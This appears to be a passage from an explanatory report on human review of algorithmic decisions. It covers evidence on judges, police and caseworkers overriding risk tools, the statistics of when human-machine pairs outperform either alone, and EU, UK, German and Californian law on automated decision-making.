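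On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining tenth beat the algorithm. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to recent cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their release rate for the next, unrelated defendants fell by up to 12 percentage points.

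In Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, judges did better than the tool. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a trial that randomly determined whether the judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. Judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature. Selective labels are a problem here too, but random assignment gives both groups about the same proportion of people who would behave well if released without cash bail. That unknown proportion cancels out when researchers compare the groups' error rates.

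Judges decided differently from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 24.5% when they had. So the score influenced them a little, but their error rate didn't change significantly. Following the score automatically would have been worse than letting judges decide with or without it, mainly because it would have demanded cash from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The trial's first report, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had also found little overall effect, with some hints that the score made judges more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men it rated as risky. Both analyses used interim data.

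Nine in ten of the mid-Atlantic judges would have done better to follow their algorithm, while the Wisconsin judges were right to be suspicious of theirs. A court therefore can't rely on another court's results to decide whether its judges should override their algorithm, and has to compare its judges' performance with the algorithm's.

Recommendations can also influence judges without giving them any information about the defendant. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) uses a natural experiment in which some bail cases came with a recommendation and others didn't. It finds that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and suggests that they change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases a defendant on the tool's advice can presumably share the blame if it goes badly. Elections seem to push judges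 toward detention instead. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They then went back to normal, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this literature and concluded that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An earlier analysis that pooled 22 observational studies found small falls in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too much on the tools, and thought this should calm fears of automation bias.

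### Police, hotline staff and automation bias

Evidence about judges is probably too reassuring to apply to a benefits office. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks where somebody could find the right answer, such as reading cockpit instruments or diagnosing a patient. Research on forecasting has more often found algorithm aversion, in which people stop listening to a machine after seeing it make mistakes.

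A bail judge has to make a prediction, while a caseworker mostly looks for an answer that is already in the file, such as what the cook earned last month. The caseworker can easily avoid looking it up by accepting the machine's answer. Studies have also found that people rely more on the machine when tasks are complex or time is short, and less when they have to answer to others for a decision. All these factors would push a caseworker with 4.8 minutes per claim and no one to answer to toward relying on the machine.

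Spanish police officers also make forecasts, but they nearly always accept the machine's result. VioGén, the domestic violence tool mentioned earlier, turns an officer's answers to 35 questions into a risk score, from negligible to extreme, that determines how much protection a woman gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that officers can raise the score by hand, but cites a 2014 study that found they kept it in 95% of cases. The outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) also reports it, citing officials. Either police behaviour has hardly changed in a decade, or these sources are repeating one old figure.

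The newspaper looked at 98 women killed by a partner or former partner after VioGén assessed them, and found that the tool had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. The interior ministry replied that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. It also said that homicide is too rare to predict well, and that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. These deaths show that the tool misses women in mortal danger, but not that officers would have found them by overriding it more often.

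An officer can improve on the score only if she has information that it leaves out. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her at low risk, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. Her neighbours had heard her screams, but they told The New York Times that nobody had interviewed them. In some places one officer handles more than 100 victims, which leaves little time to interview neighbours. The government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

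Good and bad reviewers can both agree with the machine 95% of the time. In the benefits office, the team that overrides 60% of the machine's wrong decisions and 2% of its right ones has this agreement rate. So does a team that overrides 10% of wrong decisions and 4.7% of right ones, but that team's final error rate is 9%, almost double the machine's own.

Hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than one might expect from the Spanish figures. They decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them risk scores from 1 to 20 and marked the riskiest cases as mandatory investigations, which a screener could decline only with a supervisor's approval. A fault then fed the tool wrong data, making some families' scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and checked what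 the screeners had done while unaware of the fault.

The screeners had noticed many of the underestimates. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners' suspicions were usually sound.

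Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the tool had marked as mandatory by mistake, and 34% of all the cases it marked as mandatory. A gap that small would not pass the test for a/b if the tool was usually right to mark a case as mandatory. But a correctly calculated score doesn't always lead to the right decision, and a screener might sensibly decline to investigate a high-scoring family that somebody had just visited.

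The researchers think the screeners resisted the faulty scores partly because they could still see the underlying records, where the missing history was easy to see. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool arrived. People hired afterwards may lack that skill, as Bainbridge feared of the second generation of operators. A third possible reason is that the tool showed only a number. If it had also shown the data behind the score, the screeners might have spotted the fault sooner, or they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

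### Pairs and the better partner

Only a handful of good studies cover law, so it helps to look at experiments on other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

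Human-machine pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). An organisation that only checks whether its staff do better with the machine will therefore see an improvement even if the two together do worse than the machine alone. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as caseworkers do (g = −0.27). Pairs seemed to gain when people created something, such as text or an image, though the gain could have been due to chance.

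The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people beat the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI beat people, adding them cost accuracy (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
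| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the AI systems the researchers studied, a person made the final decision. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

Those experiments predate most work with language models. In October 2026 the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis limited to generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set, and shows the same pattern. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included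 the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step. The models in published experiments are also older than those an office would buy today. Better models will presumably make the AI the stronger partner more often, and in the 2024 analysis people did the most harm when the AI was stronger.

### When a pair wins

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out mathematically when a person and a machine together do better than either alone. They record whether the person's first judgment, the machine's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. If the shared answer always stands when the person and the machine agree, the pair beats the machine only if corrective overrides (the person corrects the machine's mistake) outnumber detrimental ones (the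 person rejects the machine's right answer for her own wrong one). This is the condition for a/b in another form. The pair also beats the person only if she abandons a wrong first judgment for the machine's right answer more often than she abandons a right one for the machine's wrong answer.

The two must also make different mistakes. If a machine is right 95% of the time, a caseworker is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.5% of claims. Comparing their answers will not reveal those errors. They disagree on 14% of claims: 9.5% where the machine is right and 4.5% where the caseworker is. If someone could always tell which of them was right, the error rate would fall from the machine's 5% to 0.5%, so even a caseworker who is less accurate than the machine could help a lot.

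Always siding with the machine would settle 68% of these disagreements correctly, so the caseworker must do better than that to improve on the machine. If she settles 80% correctly, the pair's error rate is 3.3%. If the machine's accuracy rises to 99%, always siding with it settles 92% of disagreements correctly, and a caseworker who settles 80% correctly causes more errors than she prevents.

Campagner and colleagues found a related problem, which they call the "dominance trap", in seven clinical case studies. When the machine was much better than the clinicians, they intervened less to correct it and so lost the chance to contribute what they did know. The case studies also suggest that a pair can still work well despite some automation bias, as long as the person's errors and the machine's are sufficiently unrelated.

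A reviewer makes different errors from the machine mainly when she has different information. The better bail judges used facts that weren't in the algorithm's data, and the Allegheny screeners had the call and the original records. The employer's phone number would help the cook's caseworker more than a longer explanation of how the machine reached its result.

In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs also did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. One example is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the trial, an AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists working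 this way detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under ordinary double reading, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results had shown that the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could have been due to chance.

This resembles how the benefits office sends its least certain claims to caseworkers. But a radiologist still read every Swedish scan, so the trial doesn't support skipping review altogether. It also compared only radiologists with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether the AI alone would have done better than both.

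### Better overrides

Feedback is one proposal for improving reviewers' overrides, and there is some promising evidence for it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. It found that the typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers had conditions that included such feedback. Participants in the others had no way to learn when to trust the AI.

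Pairs that received feedback did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), and pairs that didn't did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Feedback seemed to matter more when the AI also explained its answers. Pairs given explanations without feedback did clearly worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). Pairs given both tended to do better (g = 0.30), but this estimate rests on only 24 results, and the true effect could be zero. Perhaps plausible explanations persuade people even when the answer is wrong, until feedback has shown them a few such cases. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the researchers call for experiments that do.

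A caseworker normally gets almost no feedback. She approves the refusal of the cook's claim and never hears of the cook again. The office could provide feedback cheaply, because it already pays a panel to re-decide a sample of claims blind. It could send each caseworker a monthly list of the sampled claims on which she and the panel disagreed, with the panel's reasons.

The EDPS suggests that reviewers judge before they see the machine's output, and Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, recommended the same for VioGén in The New York Times. But this takes the full 30 minutes per file, and it may replace one bias with another. Campagner and colleagues list "self-anchoring" among the biases that lead people to reject a machine's correct output, and a caseworker who has just typed "eligible" may be reluctant to change it. She is less likely to defend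 her first answer if a colleague settles any disagreements with the machine.

Planted errors, which security screeners already face, are most useful for measuring a. If the office slips 50 files with known mistakes into the queue and caseworkers catch 30, then a is about 0.6, and probably between 0.46 and 0.74. To measure b, the office needs files the machine got right. In a sample of 1,000 such files, 20 wrongful overrides would put b at 2%, and probably between 1% and 3%. With a at 0.6 and a machine that is right 95% of the time, review adds more errors than it removes once b passes 3.2%, so a sample of that size is just about large enough to show that b is below that level. The planted files should be rare, because reviewers who meet a lot of errors may start to expect them and override more than they would in ordinary work.

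The office can test any of these remedies with the method of the Wisconsin trial. For a month, software could show caseworkers the machine's answer on a random half of the reviewed files and hide it on the other half, and a panel could then audit both halves. The audit would show whether caseworkers who see the answer make fewer errors than those who don't, and whether they make fewer than the machine would have made alone.

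The office could also give the power to override only to people who use it well. Angelova and colleagues argue that no single oversight policy suits everyone, since the best judges should have discretion and most of the others might do better to follow the algorithm. This would be awkward in practice. A caseworker reviews 320 claims a month, and if those were chosen at random, only about 16 would contain an error, so the office would need many months to tell skill from luck. It would also have to tell most of its staff that their judgment makes things worse. It seems better to start by finding out what the good reviewers look at and teaching that to the rest, as the researchers also suggest.

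### When a human requirement does harm

If reviewers often can't catch the machine's errors, requiring human review may do harm as well as waste money. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight. Green found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the research suggests people can't do so reliably.

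Green's second criticism follows from the first. Once a law requires a human to check the output, an agency can adopt a tool that would otherwise be too inaccurate or controversial, because the human supposedly takes care of the problem. This gives the public a false sense of security. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved its output, who becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

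VioGén fits much of this description. Its defenders can say that a police officer makes the final assessment. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on such tools, told The New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Agudo said that people credit the system for successes and blame failures on humans who didn't monitor it properly. The Spanish government refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

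Green would keep human oversight and let governments use algorithms, but would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Adding a reviewer would not make a tool acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy. Second, the agency would have to publish its justification, and couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed that justification and given democratic approval.

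The Allegheny study is the best evidence against a sweeping version of the first criticism. Its screeners caught many faulty scores in real cases without special training for it, and a fully automatic system would have acted on them all. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people should keep the power to override the machine. Green could accept this, since an agency with evidence like Allegheny's would pass the test. But Allegheny got its evidence only because the tool malfunctioned after it was put into use.

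This suggests the proposal would be hard to apply, because an agency can't easily show that its reviewers will catch a tool's errors until they have worked with the tool. Experiments on old files would help, as would a silent trial followed by a small pilot, but the rule would need to allow the pilot. Claimants may also be worse off while the agency waits for approval, since people with AI usually did better than people without it in the 2024 meta-analysis.

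Another objection is that Green judges reviewers by only one of their jobs, catching errors. Crootof and colleagues would say that a person may be there to give reasons or to protect a claimant's dignity, and a caseworker can do both without catching a single error. That is a fair defence of a rule written for those purposes. It doesn't help an agency that has promised the public accuracy, and the cook in the benefits office example would still not have her rent money.

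## What does the law demand before a decision may be made without a human?

Hardly any law states how accurate or confident a machine must be before it may decide about a person without human review. Utah's agreement with Legion, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set such thresholds, but it binds only one company in one state. Legislators have mostly regulated the kind of decision, how seriously it affects someone, and whether a person truly took part in it. So it can be illegal to let a machine that is right 99.9% of the time make a decision alone, even if a caseworker who is right 90% of the time may make the same decision.

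### Article 22

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article covers the refusal of the cook's rent claim, because that decision settles a legal entitlement. It usually doesn't cover software that picks an advert for someone, because the choice of advert has little effect on them.

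The article has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the organisation must at least let her get a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, she must have explicitly consented or a law must allow it for reasons of substantial public interest.

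A benefits office can hardly use the first two exceptions. The cook has no contract with it, and her consent would not be free if refusing meant losing help with her rent. The office therefore needs a law that authorises the automation.

Germany has passed several laws on automated decisions. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Checking whether someone's income is above a fixed limit involves no discretion, because the answer follows from the rule, but deciding whether to waive a debt may well involve it, because an official has to weigh the debtor's circumstances.

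This test depends on how the legislature worded the power, and only loosely on how difficult the decision is for a machine. Whether two flatmates live together as a couple is a hard question, but German law may still treat it as having one right answer, which a court can check in full. The rule could then allow a machine to decide it. The rule does forbid automating a discretionary decision, even if officials have made it the same way in every similar case for years.

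Germany has a separate rule for social benefits that would suit the cook better. An office may fully automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it must consider relevant facts she supplied that the automatic procedure would miss. A note on her form explaining the four months of back pay would be such a fact. The office would then need a way to notice the note, which in practice means a system that defers to an official.

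### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case (C-634/21) in which a machine only produced a score and a human made the formal decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision.

The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges added that SCHUFA's argument would have left a gap, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency, having decided nothing, would have owed no explanation. They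 also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody has invoked it.

The ruling makes it harder to satisfy the law by putting a person at the end of the process, but it doesn't define how much reliance on the machine counts as "strongly". A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases surely meets that test. An office whose caseworkers agree with the machine 95% of the time is harder to classify, because that rate alone doesn't show whether they check the files. The case involved two organisations, so it is less clear how the reasoning applies when the same office runs the machine and employs the reviewer.

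Courts and regulators have since applied Article 22 to credit scores several times. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Austria's regulator ruled certain automated credit indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. In another Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. She could hardly have contested the result without an explanation, and the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, not just a complex formula.

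### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR so far. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and suspended accounts it flagged for possible fraud. It flagged, for example, detours that seemed meant to inflate the fare and trips that drivers accepted apparently without intending to complete them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*). Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

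The case began when 171 French drivers complained to CNIL, the French regulator, through a human rights group. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in decisions that significantly affected drivers, because a blocked driver earns nothing from the platform. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the EDPB.

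Uber has appealed, and a court has yet to rule. The company says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension, Sterling reports for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That defence is weak if the review came only after the account was blocked, because Article 22 requires a human to take part in the decision itself. Review on request is a safeguard for automated decisions that one of Article 22's exceptions already permits.

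Uber also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. This is a better argument, because being locked out for an hour may not be a "significant" effect on a driver, though being locked out for a fortnight certainly is. Article 22 sets no minimum duration, so the appeal court may have to set one. The authority says that software sometimes removed drivers permanently because of low ratings, but Uber says it never automated permanent removals.

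Finally, Uber calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and excludes everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on turnover, and PPC Land calculates that it was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

None of the published findings depends on how often the software was right. PPC Land points out that the GDPR allows a company to score and remove drivers. Uber could therefore lawfully have removed the same people if competent staff had first examined each case.

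A token examination would not have been enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on an earlier claim by drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed those decisions, but the court held that Uber hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, partly because it hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

### The attempt to rewrite the article

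In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a set of conditions under which they are allowed. A company could also treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

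The second change would matter most to companies. A human can make almost any decision that a machine can, only more slowly, so the contract exception covers little if "necessary" is read strictly. PPC Land notes that the analysis of Uber's case would have been different under the proposed text. Uber could have argued that removing fraudulent drivers was necessary for its contracts with them, although it would still have had to give them information and a way to contest the decision.

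AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. The EU's data protection bodies also advised keeping the ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. National governments, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, seem largely to have agreed. A letter on the German parliament's lobby register, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), complained in April that the Council's second draft hardly differed from the current law. The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), describes Article 22 as a right again, but its explanatory notes appear to keep the Commission's point about contracts.

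The governments settled their negotiating position in October. Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org. Until the two agree on a text, the original Article 22 applies.

### Britain moves the human to the end

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened this part of it. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may make most significant decisions by machine alone. But it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data. A British office could therefore refuse the cook's claim without human review, but would need a stronger legal basis to do the same with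 a disability claim if the decision used her medical records.

British law therefore now permits most off-the-loop decisions, in which a human may see the case only if the claimant objects.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to do more than routinely apply the machine's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they must weigh it up, considering all the available data and other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the machine and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. Ministers can also set out in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases, so a future government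 could make the test stricter or weaker without a new Act.

*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised reliance on nominal reviewers, finding that human involvement isn't meaningful just because somebody is in the loop. The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the machine's output. It also recommended an AI bill, an independent oversight body and prior approval for high-risk systems, none of which is law. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission to act on their own view and enough time to do so. The benefits office's caseworkers have 4.8 minutes a claim, which is too little time to meet that standard.

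### An official's duty to inquire

Officials had duties of this kind long before data protection law. In English law, a public decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. The House of Lords set out this duty in the *Tameside* case of 1976, which concerned a minister's intervention in a council's plans for its schools. A caseworker who signs the cook's refusal must therefore ask whether the cook is eligible, not only whether the machine's output looks normal. If the payslip in the file shows an obviously odd figure, reasonable steps probably include opening it.

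American law has a similar principle. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their fees without hearing or reading the evidence. "The one who decides must hear," the Supreme Court said. Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the official who decided had to consider it. By analogy, a machine may summarise the cook's file, but the person who signs must still consider its contents.

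The duty is hard to enforce. When the *Morgan* dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the court said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his decision. English judges generally let officials decide how much inquiry is enough, unless their choice is irrational. A claimant therefore needs evidence other than the official's own account of her reasoning, such as a log showing that she approved forty refusals in an hour.

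An institution also has to investigate the machine itself. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds, and officers checked each match before acting on it. In the *Bridges* case (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that these checks were an important safeguard. But it held that the force had still broken its equality duty, because it had never done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The officers' checks did not make up for this, partly because people misidentify faces too.

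### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
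- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. McClune (2026) complains in the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably* that nobody says exactly how to do this or who the person should be.

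Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A supervisor on the loop with good alarms and a stop control might therefore satisfy it. Even with that supervisor, the office could break Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody took part in the decision on the cook's claim. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must state in the instructions, but the Act sets no general minimum.

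The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Their errors will often coincide, because both look at the same two pictures and know that the machine has found a match. If each would wrongly accept one false match in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both if their errors were unrelated, but the real share is likely to be higher. A large exception covers police, border, migration and asylum work where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law, and the authorities that do this work are among the most likely users of these systems.

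These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among the duties postponed to 2 December 2027.

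### California's corroboration rule

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Afterwards, the worker gets a written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, and can ask for a description of the data it used.

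This is more demanding than requiring human approval, because the reviewer must find support for the decision. But that support may come from the system that made the decision. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that a system at its Baltimore warehouse tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override it. Under SB 947, a manager might check such a dismissal against the worker's personnel record, which could consist largely of earlier warnings from the same system. SmarterArticles describes this as checking a machine's work against the machine's own numbers.

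The penalties are small. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at that warehouse in roughly a year. An employer that did the same without any corroboration would owe $150,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation and drew the maximum penalty of $500. Workers can't sue under the Act themselves.

California's privacy regulations cover more kinds of decision, including lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. From 1 January 2027, businesses must follow the regulations' rules on automated decisions when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions,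 let them opt out. One exception applies if the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

### What proves that a person took part

These tests are more alike than the laws around them. In 2018 the EU's regulators jointly warned that organisations could not escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". They asked for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They also expected organisations to record in their risk assessments how people take part and at what stage. According to PPC Land, draft guidance that the Dutch authority opened for consultation in March 2025 says reviewers must also use their authority to overrule the machine when a case warrants it.

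None of these tests includes a minimum number of minutes per case or a target rate of overrides. An organisation has to assemble evidence and persuade the regulator with it, and each kind of evidence has its limits:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | That a proper review was impossible, as when a 30-minute job gets 4.8 minutes | That a reviewer who had 30 minutes spent them on the payslips |
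| Override rate | That something is wrong, as when a reviewer overrides nothing in 320 claims that contain about 16 errors | Whether her overrides are correct |
| Authority | That she may change a decision without asking a manager | Whether she ever dares to |
| Access to the file | That she could have found the error | Whether she looked |
| Planted errors and blind audits | What share of the machine's mistakes she catches, and how many she adds | Whether claimants felt that anyone had heard them |

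Regulators mostly ask about the first four rows, which concern whether a reviewer could have done the job, while the last row measures whether she did it. The tests above don't expressly require results for the last row, but an organisation that had them would have much stronger evidence of meaningful involvement than one with a training certificate and a written policy.

### A signature, or a better machine

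A weak test that counts a signature as human involvement can leave people worse off than having no human involved. The safeguards in Article 22 and the British Act apply only to solely automated decisions. If a machine alone refuses the cook's claim in Britain, the office must tell her about the decision and let her get a human to intervene. If a caseworker spends 4.8 minutes on the claim and signs, the office can say that a human decided, and these duties no longer apply. The cook could argue that the signature was a formality, but she would first have to suspect it, and the office holds the logs that would prove it. SB 947 avoids this problem because its notice goes to workers whose cases a human did review.

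Strict tests have the opposite fault, because they can require human review that adds errors. The caseworkers described earlier raised the error rate from 1% to 2.4% when they reviewed a 99% accurate machine. A law that made them review every claim properly would add 140 errors per 10,000 claims, even though their reviews would easily pass the tests of authority, competence and time. Germany's discretion rule could likewise keep a more accurate machine out of a whole class of decisions.

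Some people would accept those extra errors because they think claimants are owed a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. But human review is a poor substitute for measuring mistakes if lawmakers require it to prevent them. They could require this measurement by law without abolishing Article 22, which already lets them authorise full automation if they provide suitable safeguards. One safeguard could be a blind audit showing that the machine alone makes fewer serious errors than the machine and its reviewers together. Another could be the permanent random checks that German tax law already requires.

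## Do machines apply the law as well as judges do?

The best language models now apply the law more consistently than judges do on short written problems with a settled rule. Researchers know much less about how the models handle factual disputes or rules that leave room for judgment.

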